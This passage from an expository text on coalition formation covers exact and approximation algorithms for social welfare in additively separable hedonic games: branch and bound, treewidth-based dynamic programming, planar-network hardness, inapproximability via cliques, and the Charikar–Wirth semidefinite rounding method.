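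Solvers close such gaps by *branch and bound*. They split the problem into cases, compute a bound for each, and discard the cases that cannot beat the best partition found so far. In the game with p, q and r, it is enough to split on whether h and p are together:

- If x_hp = 1, the constraints give x_hq ≤ x_pq and x_hr ≤ x_pr. Whatever q or r gains by joining h, it loses through p, so the pair values add up to at most 1.
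- If x_hp = 0, the constraint x_hq + x_hr − x_qr ≤ 1 again limits them to 1.

In both cases welfare is at most 2, so the partition with h and p together is optimal. In harder games, the number of cases can grow exponentially.

### How large a game can solvers handle?

*Troika algorithm* (Aref and Ng, 2025) presents a branch-and-bound method that branches on three agents at a time. One branch puts all three in the same coalition, and the other puts at most one of their three pairs together. These cover every partition, because if two of the pairs are together, the third is too. In each branch, a linear program gives an upper bound on welfare and a fast heuristic finds a partition. The user chooses how large a gap to accept between the upper bound and the welfare of the partition found. A gap of 5 per cent of the upper bound, for example, certifies a 1.053-approximation.

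Aref and Ng report that Troika is reliable for networks with up to 5,000 links on standard hardware, and faster than the commercial solver Gurobi on most of their benchmarks. A network with 5,000 links has about 100 agents if everyone has an opinion of everyone else, or 1,000 agents if each has ten links. In 2019, Simanchev and co-authors published an exact method that solved instances with up to 300 nodes within three hours, but only for two special types of instance.

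These figures are a rough guide to what is worth trying, since the running time depends heavily on the values. Games with many overlapping conflicts tend to be difficult. For benchmarks with 2,000 nodes, researchers have mostly used heuristics, which often find good partitions but give no upper bound. A planner can run the relaxation alongside a heuristic to learn how far the heuristic's partition could be from optimal.

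### Trees and tree-like networks

In large groups, most people have no opinion of most others, so the network that links every pair with a non-zero average value has few links. Depending on the network's shape, the game can be solved exactly even with thousands of agents.

The simplest shape is a tree, a connected network without cycles. Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Coalition Structure Generation in Cooperative Graph Games*, point out that two neighbours in a tree should share a coalition exactly when their link is positive. A partition that follows this rule includes every positive link and no negative one. A negative link could end up inside a coalition only if a chain of positive links also joined its two ends, which would form a cycle. The check for connected pieces in the previous section therefore solves every tree.

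Maximising welfare on sparse networks is unusually easy compared with other goals. *Hedonic Games and Treewidth Revisited* (Hanaka and Lampis, 2022) proves that deciding whether a game has a Nash stable partition is strongly NP-hard even when the network is a star, where every link goes to the same central agent. In these games, two agents may value each other differently. Replacing both values with their average leaves the welfare of every partition unchanged, but it can change which partitions are stable.

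Many networks are almost trees. To see how this helps, suppose the agents a, b, c, d and e of the running example live along a street in that order and know only people up to two houses away. The values for a–d, a–e and b–e are then 0, and the others stay as they were. Agent a is linked only to b and c, so once we know whether b and c are together, we can decide where a should go without looking at d and e.

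We can therefore work along the street with three overlapping groups, {a,b,c}, {b,c,d} and {c,d,e}. At each step, we place the agent who drops out of the group and record the best total so far for two cases, one with the remaining two agents together and one with them apart. We count the value between those two agents in the next step.

| Agents already placed | Remaining pair | Best total if together | Best total if apart |
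|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | 6 | 3 |
| a, b | c, d | 7 | 8 |
| a, b, e | c, d (now with their own value) | **13** | 10 |

In the first row, a gains 3 + 3 by joining b and c if they are together, but only 3 if they are apart. In the second row, if c and d are together, b's best choice is to join them, which gives 2 − 1 plus the 6 from the first row. If c and d are apart, b joins c for 2 + 6. In the last row, if c and d are together, we add the 6 between them and e stays alone. If they are apart, e joins d. The best partition is {a,b,c,d},{e}, with a total of 13 and a welfare of 26. The four can now stay together because a and d no longer clash.

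On a street with 100 agents, there are 98 such groups with five partitions each, so the method checks only 490 cases instead of the more than 10^115 partitions of all 100 agents.

The general version of this idea is a *tree decomposition*. It arranges overlapping groups of agents, called bags, in a tree so that

- every agent is in at least one bag,
- every two linked agents are together in at least one bag,
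- the bags that contain any given agent form a connected part of the tree.

The *width* of a decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the *treewidth* of a network is the smallest width that any decomposition achieves. The street and a ring both have treewidth 2. For the ring, removing one agent leaves a path, which bags of two neighbours can cover, and adding the removed agent to every bag gives a decomposition of width 2. Trees have treewidth 1, a square grid with r rows has treewidth r, and a group of n agents who all have opinions of each other has treewidth n − 1. The running example therefore has treewidth 4, the highest possible for five agents.

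Voice and colleagues prove that, given a tree decomposition of width w, their algorithm finds the best partition in about w^w · n steps, up to a factor polynomial in w. It works from the outer bags inwards, as in the street example, and stores the best total for each way of splitting the agents that two neighbouring bags share. For any fixed w, the time grows linearly with the number of agents. *Computational Complexity of Hedonic Games on Sparse Graphs* (Hanaka, Kiya and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar bound. It also shows that finding the partition that makes the worst-off agent as happy as possible is NP-hard already at treewidth 2, though only when the values can be very large. For fractional games, *Maximizing Utilitarian and Egalitarian Welfare of Fractional Hedonic Games on Tree-like Graphs* (Hanaka, Ikeyama and Ono, 2023) gives an algorithm whose running time has the treewidth in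 the exponent of n.

The width matters far more than the number of agents. A bag of six agents has 203 partitions, a bag of 11 has 678,570, and a bag of 21 has nearly 5 × 10^14. Hanaka and colleagues motivate their work by noting that social networks are often sparse and tree-like. But a single office of 21 people who all have opinions of each other makes the treewidth at least 20, so it is worth checking for such groups before relying on this method.

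### Tree-like networks with a size cap

A cap on coalition size means the table needs more entries. Suppose coalitions on the street can have at most three agents. The second row's entry of 7 for c and d together comes from a coalition of four, but the table doesn't show this, so we would need separate entries for coalitions of different sizes. The best partition under the cap is {a,b,c},{d,e}, with a total of 10.

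Fioravantes and colleagues extend the method in this way for symmetric games with non-negative whole-number values. For each bag, they store which of its agents share a coalition and how many members each of those agents' coalitions has so far. With treewidth tw and a cap of C, a bag needs at most (tw + 1)^(tw+1) · (C + 1)^(tw+1) entries, or 1,728 when tw = 2 and C = 3. The running time is (tw·C)^O(tw) times a polynomial in n, where O(tw) is at most a constant times tw.

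Since C never needs to exceed n, this is polynomial for any fixed treewidth, but the power of n may grow with the treewidth. Without a cap, the time is proportional to n times a factor that depends only on the treewidth. Fioravantes and colleagues show that the cap makes such a running time unlikely, even for networks with a small *treedepth*. A single agent has treedepth 1, and a network has treedepth at most k if we can remove one agent from each connected piece to leave networks of treedepth at most k − 1. A star has treedepth 2, because removing the centre leaves only single agents. A path of seven agents has treedepth 3, because removing the middle agent leaves two paths of three, and removing the middle of each leaves only single agents.

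The problem with a cap is *W[1]-hard* when parameterized by treedepth, even if all values are 0 or 1. This is strong evidence that no algorithm runs in time f(treedepth) times a fixed power of n, however fast f grows. The same evidence applies to treewidth, because treewidth is always smaller than treedepth. The hard games in the proof have very large caps, on the order of the cube of the size of the original problem. The algorithm remains useful for cars or small teams, where the cap is low.

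A large cap on group size is less of a problem if the network has a small *vertex cover*, which is a set of agents that includes at least one end of every link. Suppose that five supervisors and 200 trainees must form groups of at most 50, and the trainees care only about which supervisors they get. The supervisors are a vertex cover, and there are only 52 ways to divide them into groups. For each of these, the algorithm by Fioravantes and colleagues uses a maximum-weight matching to assign trainees to the free places. A trainee's value for a place is the sum of their values for the supervisors in that group. The running time is vc^O(vc) times a polynomial in n, whatever the cap, where vc is the size of the smallest vertex cover.

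Much faster algorithms are unlikely. The *exponential time hypothesis* is the widely held assumption that 3-SAT takes exponential time. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a set of variables satisfies every clause in a formula, where each clause offers three alternatives such as "x or y or not z". Fioravantes and colleagues show that, if the hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the problem with a cap in time (C·vc)^o(vc+C) multiplied by a polynomial in n, where o(vc + C) is an exponent that grows more slowly than vc + C. Treewidth is never larger than vc, so the exponent in their treewidth algorithm is also essentially the best possible. The proof covers only caps that are at least as large as the vertex cover. They leave open whether C^O(tw) is achievable when the cap is smaller than the treewidth.

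### Planar networks

A network is *planar* if we can draw it on paper without any links crossing. Bachrach and colleagues give the example of countries that interact only with their neighbours. Planar networks have few links, at most 3n − 6 for n agents, and many problems are easier to solve on them. But some, such as square grids, are far from tree-like.

Voice and colleagues prove that maximising welfare stays NP-hard on planar networks. They translate 3-SAT formulas into games with values of 1, 0 and −2. A pair of agents represents each variable, which is true if the two are together and false if they are apart. Small triangular building blocks carry these truth values or enforce a clause, because each block reaches its highest value only for the permitted combinations. All the blocks can reach their highest values at once if and only if the formula has a solution. The main difficulty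 is that the connections between variables and clauses may have to cross, so a special block lets two truth values pass through each other without any links crossing.

A formula with m clauses becomes a game with about m² agents. An algorithm whose running time is exponential in something much smaller than √n would therefore solve 3-SAT faster than the exponential time hypothesis allows. The algorithm by Voice and colleagues comes close to this limit, with a running time of n^O(√n). It relies on planar networks having treewidth at most of order √n. Hanaka and colleagues cite a bound of 3.183√n − 1, which rounds down to 30 for 100 agents. A bag can then contain up to 31 agents, which have about 10^25 partitions, so in the worst case even 100 agents are too many for this method.

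### Approximation when the network is sparse

When an exact solution is out of reach, a sparse network still allows much better guarantees than the n-approximation that a matching gives in general. Bachrach and colleagues prove the following ratios for polynomial-time algorithms:

| Network | Ratio |
|---|---|
| planar | 18 |
| excludes some network with h nodes as a minor | O(h² log h) |
| at most Δ positive links per agent | Δ + 1 |
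| treewidth k | O(k²) |

A *minor* of a network is any network we can get from it by deleting nodes or links and merging linked nodes. For example, no planar network has the network of five mutually linked nodes as a minor. The ratio for treewidth k is meant for networks whose treewidth is too large for an exact solution, and the algorithm does not need k as an input.

All four algorithms look for a small number of partitions that never put two agents with a negative link in the same coalition. Together, the partitions must cover every positive link, meaning that at least one of them puts the two linked agents in the same coalition. Let P be the sum of all positive links. If there are t partitions, their pair values add up to at least P, so the best partition has a value of at least P/t. No partition can have a value above P, so the best one is a t-approximation.

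For planar networks, 18 partitions are enough:

1. Divide the positive links into three forests, which are networks without cycles. A theorem by Nash-Williams guarantees that this is possible, because any s agents in a planar network have at most 3s − 6 links among them.
2. Choose a root in each tree of a forest and separate the links at odd distances from the root from those at even distances. Each of the two halves consists of separate stars, in which one agent is linked to several others. There are now six sets of stars.
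3. Colour the agents with four colours so that no two linked agents have the same colour. The outer agents of a star have at most three colours, since none of them shares the colour of the centre.
4. For each set of stars, form three partitions. Each puts every centre together with its outer agents of one colour and leaves everyone else alone. Agents of the same colour have no links to each other, so a coalition contains only positive links from the centre.

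This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 partitions. The algorithms for excluded minors and for treewidth use the same steps but need more forests and more colours.

For networks with at most Δ positive links per agent, the partitions are even simpler. Vizing's theorem says that we can colour the positive links with Δ + 1 colours so that no two links of the same colour share an agent, which makes each colour a matching. In the original running example, c has three positive links and no agent has more, so the guaranteed ratio is Δ + 1 = 4. Three matchings are enough here: a–b with c–d, a–c with d–e, and b–c alone. Their pair values are 9, 5 and 2, and the best one has a welfare of 18.

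A maximum-weight matching is at least as good as any of these, so it has the same guarantee without the colouring. For 1,000 agents with at most three friends each, it is therefore a 4-approximation, however many enemies they have.

The ratio of 18 for planar networks can probably be improved. Bachrach and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. The usual technique for planar networks removes a few links to make the network tree-like, then solves what remains exactly. It fails here because the removed links may hold most of the positive value, leaving mainly negative links.

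## What can be guaranteed in every additively separable game

When a game is too large to solve exactly and has no structure that helps, we can still compute a maximum-weight matching, whose welfare is always at least 1/n of the optimum. This guarantee is weak, but unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm has a much better one for all additively separable games.

### Why a matching is an n-approximation

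The proof uses the sports league from the section on size caps, with all n agents in one league. If n is odd and the agents are numbered from 0 to n − 1, agents i and j meet in the round whose number is the remainder of i + j divided by n. Each agent has at most one opponent per round, so every round is a matching, and every pair meets in exactly one of the n rounds. If n is even, all but one of the agents follow this schedule, which takes n − 1 rounds, and the last agent meets whoever would otherwise sit out.

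With a, b, c, d and e as numbers 0 to 4, the running example has this schedule:

| Round | Pairs | Sum of the positive values |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | b–e, c–d | 6 |
| 1 | a–b, c–e | 3 |
| 2 | a–c, d–e | 5 |
| 3 | a–d, b–c | 2 |
| 4 | a–e, b–d | 0 |

Let P again be the sum of all positive pair values, which is 16 here. If we drop the negative pairs, each round is still a matching, and the values of the rounds add up to P. The best round is therefore worth at least P/n, and a maximum-weight matching is at least as good. The pair values inside the coalitions of any partition add up to at most P, so the matching is an n-approximation. Bullinger and Romen (2023), in *Online Coalition Formation under Random Arrival or Coalition Dissolution*, give this proof and take the schedule from a more general theorem by Baranyai. In the example, the average round is worth 3.2, the best round 6, and the maximum-weight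 matching 9.

The argument used for size caps, which sets up a separate league inside each coalition of an optimal partition, also gives a sharper bound when there is no cap. If the largest coalition in some optimal partition has k agents, the maximum-weight matching is a k-approximation, however large n is. For example, if the best partition of 1,000 employees consists of teams of at most five, the matching has at least a fifth of the optimal welfare.

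### How badly a matching can do

The guarantee of n is tight when n is odd. If 21 agents all value each other at 1, the grand coalition has a welfare of 21 × 20 = 420. A matching leaves one agent alone and forms ten pairs worth 2 each, so its welfare is 20 and the ratio is 21. With 20 agents, the grand coalition has a welfare of 380 and the matching has 20, so the ratio is 19. For any even n, the two welfares are n(n − 1) and n, so the ratio is n − 1.

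These games are easy because nobody dislikes anyone, but after a small change the simple checks fail too. Take two groups of ten agents who value each other at 1 within the group and at −1 across groups, except for one pair of agents from different groups who value each other at 1. This pair connects the two groups, so the game no longer splits into independent parts. The grand coalition has a welfare of −16 and the maximum-weight matching has 20, while keeping the two groups apart gives 180. That is optimal because any partition other than the grand coalition separates at least one of the 91 positive pairs, and the remaining 90 contribute at most 180.

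The matching is therefore a sensible starting point for a search that merges coalitions and moves single agents as long as welfare rises. The guarantee of n still holds because no step lowers welfare. In the game with two groups, merging pairs within each group leads to the optimum. In the running example, the search does not improve on the matching. Merging {a,b} with {c,d} would change the sum of pair values by 3 − 5 + 2 − 1 = −1, and no other merger or single move raises welfare, so the search stops at a welfare of 18 instead of 20.

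The next results show that no other fast method can replace n with a substantially smaller ratio.

### Enemy-averse games and cliques

A *clique* is a set of nodes in a network in which every two are linked. Finding the largest clique is NP-hard. Zuckerman proved in *Linear Degree Extractors and the Inapproximability of Max Clique and Chromatic Number* (2007) that, for every fixed ε > 0, it is also NP-hard to find a clique whose size is within a factor of n^(1−ε) of the largest, where n is the number of nodes. Any single node is a clique within a factor of n, so the theorem leaves little room for a better guarantee. With ε = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the ratio n^(1−ε) is about 501. However, the theorem concerns how the ratio grows with n, so it does not rule out a better ratio for networks of one particular size.

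Flammini and colleagues use the hardness of finding cliques to prove that approximating social welfare within a factor of n^(1−ε) is NP-hard in enemy-averse games. They turn a network into a game in which the nodes are agents, linked nodes are mutual friends and unlinked nodes are mutual enemies. They then suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm returns an n^(1−ε)-approximation for every such game.

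1. Let ω be the size of the largest clique. If its members form a coalition and everyone else is alone, social welfare is ω(ω − 1), so the optimum is at least that.
2. In the algorithm's partition, take any agent who shares a coalition with an enemy and leave it on its own. This raises welfare because one enemy outweighs all possible friends. Repeat until every coalition is a clique.
3. Let k be the size of the largest of these cliques. No agent has a utility above k − 1, so welfare is at most n(k − 1).

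Together, these steps give

ω(ω − 1) ≤ n^(1−ε) · n(k − 1) = n^(2−ε) · (k − 1).

Since ω is at least k, (ω/k)² is at most ω(ω − 1)/(k(k − 1)), which is at most n^(2−ε). Taking square roots, k is within a factor of n^(1−ε/2) of ω. The algorithm would therefore find cliques this large in polynomial time, which is impossible unless P = NP.

If we can find largest cliques, we can get a good partition by repeatedly taking a largest clique among the remaining agents and making it a coalition. *Cluster deletion in cographs, permutation graphs, and graphs with bounded clique number* (2025) cites a proof that this greedy method is a 2-approximation for dividing a network into cliques with as many links inside them as possible, which is the same as maximising welfare in a symmetric enemy-averse game. When the method takes a clique of k agents, it gains k(k − 1)/2 links. An optimal partition gives each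 of these agents at most k − 1 links, because no larger clique remains, so taking them out removes at most k(k − 1) links from the optimal partition. The ratio can be as bad as 2, for example when four agents in a row are friends only with their neighbours and the method pairs the middle two, leaving the others alone.

If an enemy-averse game has no group of more than c mutual friends, for a fixed c, the same paper gives a polynomial-time algorithm with a ratio slightly below 2 (3/2 for c = 3 and 12/7 for c = 4). This is far better than the general bound. Random enemy-averse games are also much easier than the worst case.

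One-sided enmity complicates this only a little. An agent in a coalition of k agents has k − 1 values for the others, and they have k − 1 values for it. If two or more of these 2(k − 1) values are negative, their sum is negative, so total welfare rises if the agent is alone instead. If exactly one is negative, the sum is 2k − 3 − n, which is non-negative only if k is at least (n + 3)/2. An optimal partition can therefore contain an enemy relation only in a coalition with more than half of all agents, and there can be only one such coalition.

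Flammini and colleagues show that the best partition into cliques of mutual friends is always a (1 + √2)/2-approximation, or about 1.21, and some games come close to this ratio. Suppose 100 agents are all friends, except that 29 of them each regard a different one of the other 71 as an enemy. The grand coalition has a welfare of 9,900 − 29 × 101 = 6,971. The best partition into cliques separates the 29 from the 71 and has a welfare of 29 × 28 + 71 × 70 = 5,782, which is lower by a factor of 1.206.

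The same paper also gives a *strategyproof* mechanism, meaning that no agent gains by lying about its friends and enemies. The mechanism goes through the agents in a fixed order, pairs each with its first free mutual friend, and guarantees a ratio of (1 + √2)n.

### Hardness with small penalties

In enemy-averse games, the penalty for an enemy grows with the number of agents, but welfare is hard to approximate even without this growth. Bullinger and colleagues prove in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that an n^(1−ε)-approximation remains NP-hard in symmetric games where all values are −v, 0 or 1, for any fixed v of at least 1.

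Their reduction also starts from a network in which we want a large clique. The game has one agent for each node and one extra agent, the hub:

- the hub and every node agent value each other at 1,
- two node agents value each other at 0 if their nodes are linked,
- two node agents value each other at −v if their nodes are not linked.

A clique with ω nodes gives a partition with welfare 2ω, because the hub can form a coalition with the clique's members. Conversely, we can turn any partition into a clique without losing welfare.

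1. Dissolve every coalition that does not contain the hub. No values inside these coalitions are positive, so welfare does not fall.
2. If the hub's coalition contains two node agents whose nodes are not linked, leave one of them alone. The sum of pair values loses the 1 between that agent and the hub but gains at least v, which is at least 1.
3. Repeat the second step until the node agents with the hub form a clique. If it has k members, the welfare is now 2k.

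The original partition therefore had a welfare of at most 2k. So the optimal welfare is exactly 2ω, and a c-approximation yields a clique of at least ω/c nodes. A fast n^(1−ε)-approximation for these games would contradict the theorem about cliques. The one extra agent does not change how the ratio grows. The published proof counts each pair only once, so it has ω where this one has 2ω, but the factor of 2 cancels in the ratio.

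Take a network with four nodes p, q, r and s. Nodes p, q and r are all linked to each other, and s is linked only to r. The largest clique is {p,q,r}, and the pairs p–s and q–s are not linked. Here are some of the possible coalitions, with all other agents alone:

| With the hub | SW if v = 1 | SW if v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| p, q, r | **6** | **6** |
| r, s | 4 | 4 |
| p, r, s | 4 | −4 |
| p, q, r, s | 4 | −12 |

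A larger penalty makes the bad coalitions worse but leaves the optimum at 6. If the conversion starts with everyone together and v = 1, the initial welfare is 4. Removing s leaves the largest clique, but removing p and then q leaves only {r,s}. A welfare of 4 guarantees only that the clique has at least two members, which is true in both cases.

Matchings achieve very little welfare in these games because every positive pair includes the hub. A maximum-weight matching therefore pairs the hub with one other agent and has a welfare of 2. This corresponds to a clique of one node in the network, and the theorem implies that no polynomial-time algorithm always does much better.

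The same hub, with penalties of 1, already appears in *Optimal Coalition Structures in Cooperative Graph Games* (Bachrach, Kohli and colleagues, 2011), an early version of the previous section's paper on planar networks. Like the 2025 paper, it notes that the hardness does not come from very low negative values. Its proof extracts a clique whose number of nodes is at least a ninth of the sum of the partition's pair values, whereas removing agents one at a time loses nothing. It also relies on an older theorem about cliques, which rules out a ratio of n^(1−ε) only under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

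Their way of counting has the advantage of extending to penalties below 1. Suppose the penalty is v = 1/10. If the hub's coalition contains m node agents and has positive welfare, fewer than 10m pairs of them are unlinked, so each is unlinked to fewer than 20 others on average. We can find a clique by repeatedly choosing the remaining agent with the fewest unlinked agents and discarding the agents not linked to it. A standard bound guarantees that this clique has at least m/21 members. Losing a factor of 21 does not matter when the ratio grows almost like n, so any fixed penalty, however small, is enough for hardness. The argument does not apply to friend-appreciating games, because their penalty of 1/n shrinks as the game grows.

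A hub game is hard to approximate only if it has enough dislikes to make its total value negative, which fits with the logarithmic guarantee for games with V ≥ 0. If v = 1 and the total value is at least 0, there are no more unlinked pairs than nodes, so each node is unlinked to at most two others on average. The same greedy method then finds a clique with at least a third of all nodes, which makes the game easy to approximate within a factor of 3.

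### Games with values of −1 and 1

The hub game still uses the value 0, which we can avoid if two agents may value each other differently. For each linked pair, such as p and q, let p value q at 1 and q value p at −1. The two values cancel whenever p and q share a coalition, so every partition's welfare is unchanged. With v = 1, all values are now −1 or 1, and Bullinger and colleagues conclude that an n^(1−ε)-approximation is NP-hard for these games too. The maximum welfare may therefore be very hard to approximate even when a planner asks people only whether they like or dislike each colleague.

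This trick does not work if values must also be symmetric, but no constant ratio is possible for those games unless P = NP. Bullinger and colleagues left this question open, and Pagano and Schlenga mention no answer in their May 2026 review of the literature. No paper on hedonic games seems to give a proof, but we can build one from a technique for another problem.

In *Inapproximability of Maximum Weighted Edge Biclique and Its Applications* (2007), Tan studied how to choose nodes on both sides of a two-sided network so that the links between them have the highest total weight. Tan eliminated weights of 0 by making many copies of each node and replacing the zeros between copies with random values of −1 and 1, which nearly cancel out. *Low Rank Approximation of Binary Matrices* (2015) replaces the random values with a *Hadamard matrix*, a square table of −1s and 1s in which any two columns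 agree in exactly half the rows.

If N is a power of 2, we can build such a table with N rows. We start from a single 1 and repeatedly arrange four copies of the current table in a square, reversing all signs in the bottom right copy. The entries where any s rows meet any t columns add up to at most √(N·s·t) in absolute value. *On the Complexity of Robust PCA and ℓ1-norm Low-Rank Matrix Approximation* (2015) uses a bound of this kind. For N = 1,024, the table has more than a million entries, but their sum is at most 32,768.

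We take a hub game with n agents and v = 1, and replace each agent with N copies, where N is a power of 2 between 4n⁴ and 8n⁴. If two agents value each other at 1 or −1, so do all their copies. If they value each other at 0, copy x of one and copy y of the other value each other at the entry in row x and column y of the Hadamard matrix. We use the same matrix for the copies of a single agent. The new game is symmetric and contains only the values −1 and 1.

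1. *The Hadamard values barely matter.* Take two agents who value each other at 0. In any partition, the values between their copies inside coalitions add up to at most N√N in absolute value, by the bound above and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. All the Hadamard values inside coalitions together, including those between copies of the same agent, add up to at most n²N√N/2. Since N is at least 4n⁴, this is at most N²/4.
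2. *The optimum is high.* Put all copies of the hub and of the ω agents in a largest clique into one coalition. The hub's copies contribute ωN², so the pair values add up to at least (ω − 1/4)N².
3. *We can go back to the original game.* Given a partition of the copies, choose one copy of each agent at random, and put two agents together if their chosen copies share a coalition. The probability that two agents end up together is the share of the N² pairs of their copies that are together. If the pair values in the partition of the copies add up to X, the expected sum in the original game is therefore at least X/N² − 1/4.

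A c-approximation of the new game has X at least (ω − 1/4)N²/c. It gives a partition of the hub game whose pair values add up to at least ω/c − 1/2 on average, and removing agents one at a time turns this partition into a clique of at least that size. We don't need randomness for the third step, because we can choose the copies one by one so that the expected sum never falls. So a c-approximation algorithm for symmetric games with values of −1 and 1 would approximate the largest clique within a factor of 2c, which is impossible for constant c unless P = NP.

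The new game has at most 8n⁵ agents, so the same argument rules out any ratio that grows like the number of agents raised to a fixed power below 1/5. It does not rule out ratios between that and the ratio of n guaranteed by a matching, such as √n.

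## When the values sum to zero or more: a logarithmic guarantee

The games used to prove the n^(1−ε) barrier have so many dislikes that their total value V is negative. When V is at least 0, Bullinger and colleagues prove that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm has a ratio that grows only like log n. They switch to an objective that also counts the values between coalitions, then apply a clustering algorithm from Charikar and Wirth's *Maximizing quadratic programs* (2004).

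### Correlation welfare

The *correlation welfare* of a partition π is

CW(π) = ½ · (value inside coalitions − value across coalitions),

where both values are sums over ordered pairs of agents. With symmetric values, this means adding w(i,j) for every pair that shares a coalition and subtracting it for every pair that doesn't. Separating two agents who value each other at −5 therefore earns 5, whereas in social welfare it earns nothing.

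The value inside coalitions is SW(π), and the values inside and across add up to V. So the value across is V − SW(π), and CW(π) = ½ · (2·SW(π) − V), or

SW(π) = CW(π) + V/2.

Since V/2 is the same for every partition, the two measures rank all partitions in the same order and so have the same optimal ones. In the running example, the values in the partition {a,b,c},{d,e} sum to 20 within coalitions and −14 across them, so its correlation welfare is ½ · (20 + 14) = 17. The difference from its social welfare of 20 is V/2 = 3.

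A partition's approximation ratio can still differ between the two measures. Suppose three agents have pair values of 1, −3 and 0. The best partition groups only the pair with value 1, which gives a CW of 1 + 3 = 4 and an SW of 2. Leaving everyone alone gives a CW of −1 + 3 = 2 and an SW of 0, so it is a 2-approximation for correlation welfare but not a c-approximation for social welfare for any c.

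Asking for a better ratio in CW doesn't help. If we replace −3 with −x, leaving everyone alone has a ratio of (x + 1)/(x − 1), which equals c when x = (c + 1)/(c − 1). With x = 201, a partition with no welfare at all is within 1 per cent of the best CW. (The formula for x in the version of this example by Bullinger and colleagues contains a misprint.)

In these games V is negative, and the problem disappears when V is at least 0. Let π be a c-approximation for CW and π* an optimal partition. Then

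SW(π*) = CW(π*) + V/2 ≤ c · CW(π) + V/2 ≤ c · (CW(π) + V/2) = c · SW(π).

The second inequality holds because c is at least 1 and V/2 is not negative. So π is also a c-approximation for social welfare.

### Two coalitions are enough

Correlation welfare is easier to work with because we can restrict the search to partitions into at most two coalitions and lose only a factor of 2. Suppose we assign each coalition of an optimal partition to the left or right by a fair coin toss. Agents from the same coalition stay together, while agents from different coalitions end up on the same side half the time, so the values between them cancel on average. The expected CW is therefore the sum of the pair values inside the optimal coalitions, which is SW(π*)/2, and at least one outcome of the coin tosses achieves at least this value.

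So some split into two sides has a correlation welfare (CW) of at least SW(π*)/2. If V is at least 0, SW(π*) is at least CW(π*), so the split has at least half the optimal CW. One side may have to stay empty. In a game of two mutual friends, for example, separating them gives a negative CW.

In the running example, the coin tosses put {a,b,c} and {d,e} together half the time, for a CW of 3, and keep them apart otherwise, for a CW of 17. The average is 10, half the optimal welfare of 20. The best partition here has two coalitions, so allowing only two loses no welfare, but with many small groups the restriction can reduce the optimal welfare by almost the full factor of 2. Suppose ten couples value their partners at 18 and everyone else at −1. Then V = 0, and putting each couple in its own coalition gives a welfare of 360. With only two coalitions, the best partition puts five couples in each,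 for a welfare of 200.

Wirth (2005), in *Approximation Algorithms for Clustering*, also covers games with a negative V. Leaving everyone alone has a CW of −V/2, so the identity gives

CW(π*) = SW(π*) − V/2 ≤ 2 · (best CW with two sides) + (CW of everyone alone).

Therefore, if an algorithm approximates the best two-sided split within a factor of c, choosing the better of its split and putting each agent in its own coalition gives a (2c + 1)-approximation for correlation welfare in every game. But when V is negative, the better option may be to put each agent in its own coalition, which has zero social welfare.

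### The Charikar–Wirth algorithm

It remains to find a good split into two sides. Let x_i be 1 if agent i is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The product x_i·x_j is 1 when i and j are together and −1 when they are apart, so

CW = Σ w(i,j) · x_i · x_j, over all pairs of agents.

Maximising this expression is NP-hard, because MaxCut is the special case in which no value is positive. Charikar and Wirth's algorithm has four steps.

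1. *Vector relaxation.* Replace each x_i with a vector v_i of length 1 in n dimensions, and each product x_i·x_j with the inner product v_i·v_j, which is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Then choose the vectors that maximise the sum. This is a *semidefinite program*, which computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired precision. Every split is still allowed, since we can let all vectors point in one of two opposite directions, so the maximum R is at least the best two-sided CW.
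2. *Random projection.* Draw a random vector r whose n coordinates are independent standard normal numbers, and compute v_i·r for each agent. This turns each vector into a single number. The expected product of the numbers for i and j is exactly v_i·v_j, because different coordinates of r are uncorrelated and each has variance 1.
3. *Scaling and truncation.* Divide every number by T = 2√(ln n), where ln is the natural logarithm. Replace anything above 1 with 1 and anything below −1 with −1, and call the results y_i.
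4. *Randomised rounding.* Put each agent on the left with probability (1 + y_i)/2 and on the right otherwise, independently of the others. Then x_i has expectation y_i, and x_i·x_j has expectation y_i·y_j.

In the running example, the best vectors lie in a plane, so we can describe each by its direction. They give R ≈ 18.5, compared with 17 for the best split. The vectors for a and b point in almost the same direction, and the vector for e points almost directly opposite. The vector for c, who has friends on both sides, lies in between. Suppose the random vector has coordinates 1.5 and −0.5 in this plane. With n = 5, T is about 2.54.

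| Agent | Direction | Projection | y | Probability of left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | −7° | 1.55 | 0.61 | 81% |
| b | 4° | 1.46 | 0.58 | 79% |
| c | 48° | 0.63 | 0.25 | 62% |
| d | 129° | −1.33 | −0.53 | 24% |
| e | 184° | −1.46 | −0.57 | 21% |

The most likely split is {a,b,c},{d,e}, but the expected CW of the rounding is only 5.3. We can repeat the last three steps many times and keep the best split. The last step can also be done without randomness, as Alon, Makarychev and colleagues (2004) point out in *Quadratic Forms on Graphs*. The expected CW is linear in each y_i, so for at least one of the values 1 and −1, moving y_i there doesn't lower it. We can do this for each agent in turn. With the numbers in the table, a, b and c move to 1 and then d and e move to −1, which gives the optimal partition.

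The logarithmic ratio is older than its use in clustering. Wirth writes that he and Charikar learned only after submitting their paper that others had already proved similar results for the same quadratic problem. He describes the algorithm as a version of a proof by Megretski.

### Where the logarithm comes from

Without truncation, the expected CW would be exactly R/T². We could then choose T = 1 and lose nothing, but y_i has to lie between −1 and 1 to give a probability, and a normally distributed number often falls outside that range. The largest of n such numbers is typically around √(2 ln n), so T must grow like √(ln n) to make truncation rare for all agents. Each pair's value is multiplied by two of the scaled numbers, so the loss is a factor of T².

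The proof also has to bound the damage when truncation does happen. Wirth shows that it changes the expected product for any pair by less than 8e^(−T²/2). If A is the sum of |w(i,j)| over all pairs, then

expected CW > R/T² − 8e^(−T²/2) · A.

A could be much larger than B, the best two-sided CW, but it is at most n times as large. The league schedule from the previous section contains a matching whose pairs have absolute values adding up to at least A/n. We place each matched pair on the same side if its value is positive and on opposite sides if it is negative, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which side its first member takes. Each matched pair then contributes its absolute value and all other pairs contribute zero on average, so B is at least A/n.

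With T² = 4 ln n, the factor e^(−T²/2) is 1/n², and the error is at most 8B/n. Since R is at least B,

expected CW > (1/(4 ln n) − 8/n) · B.

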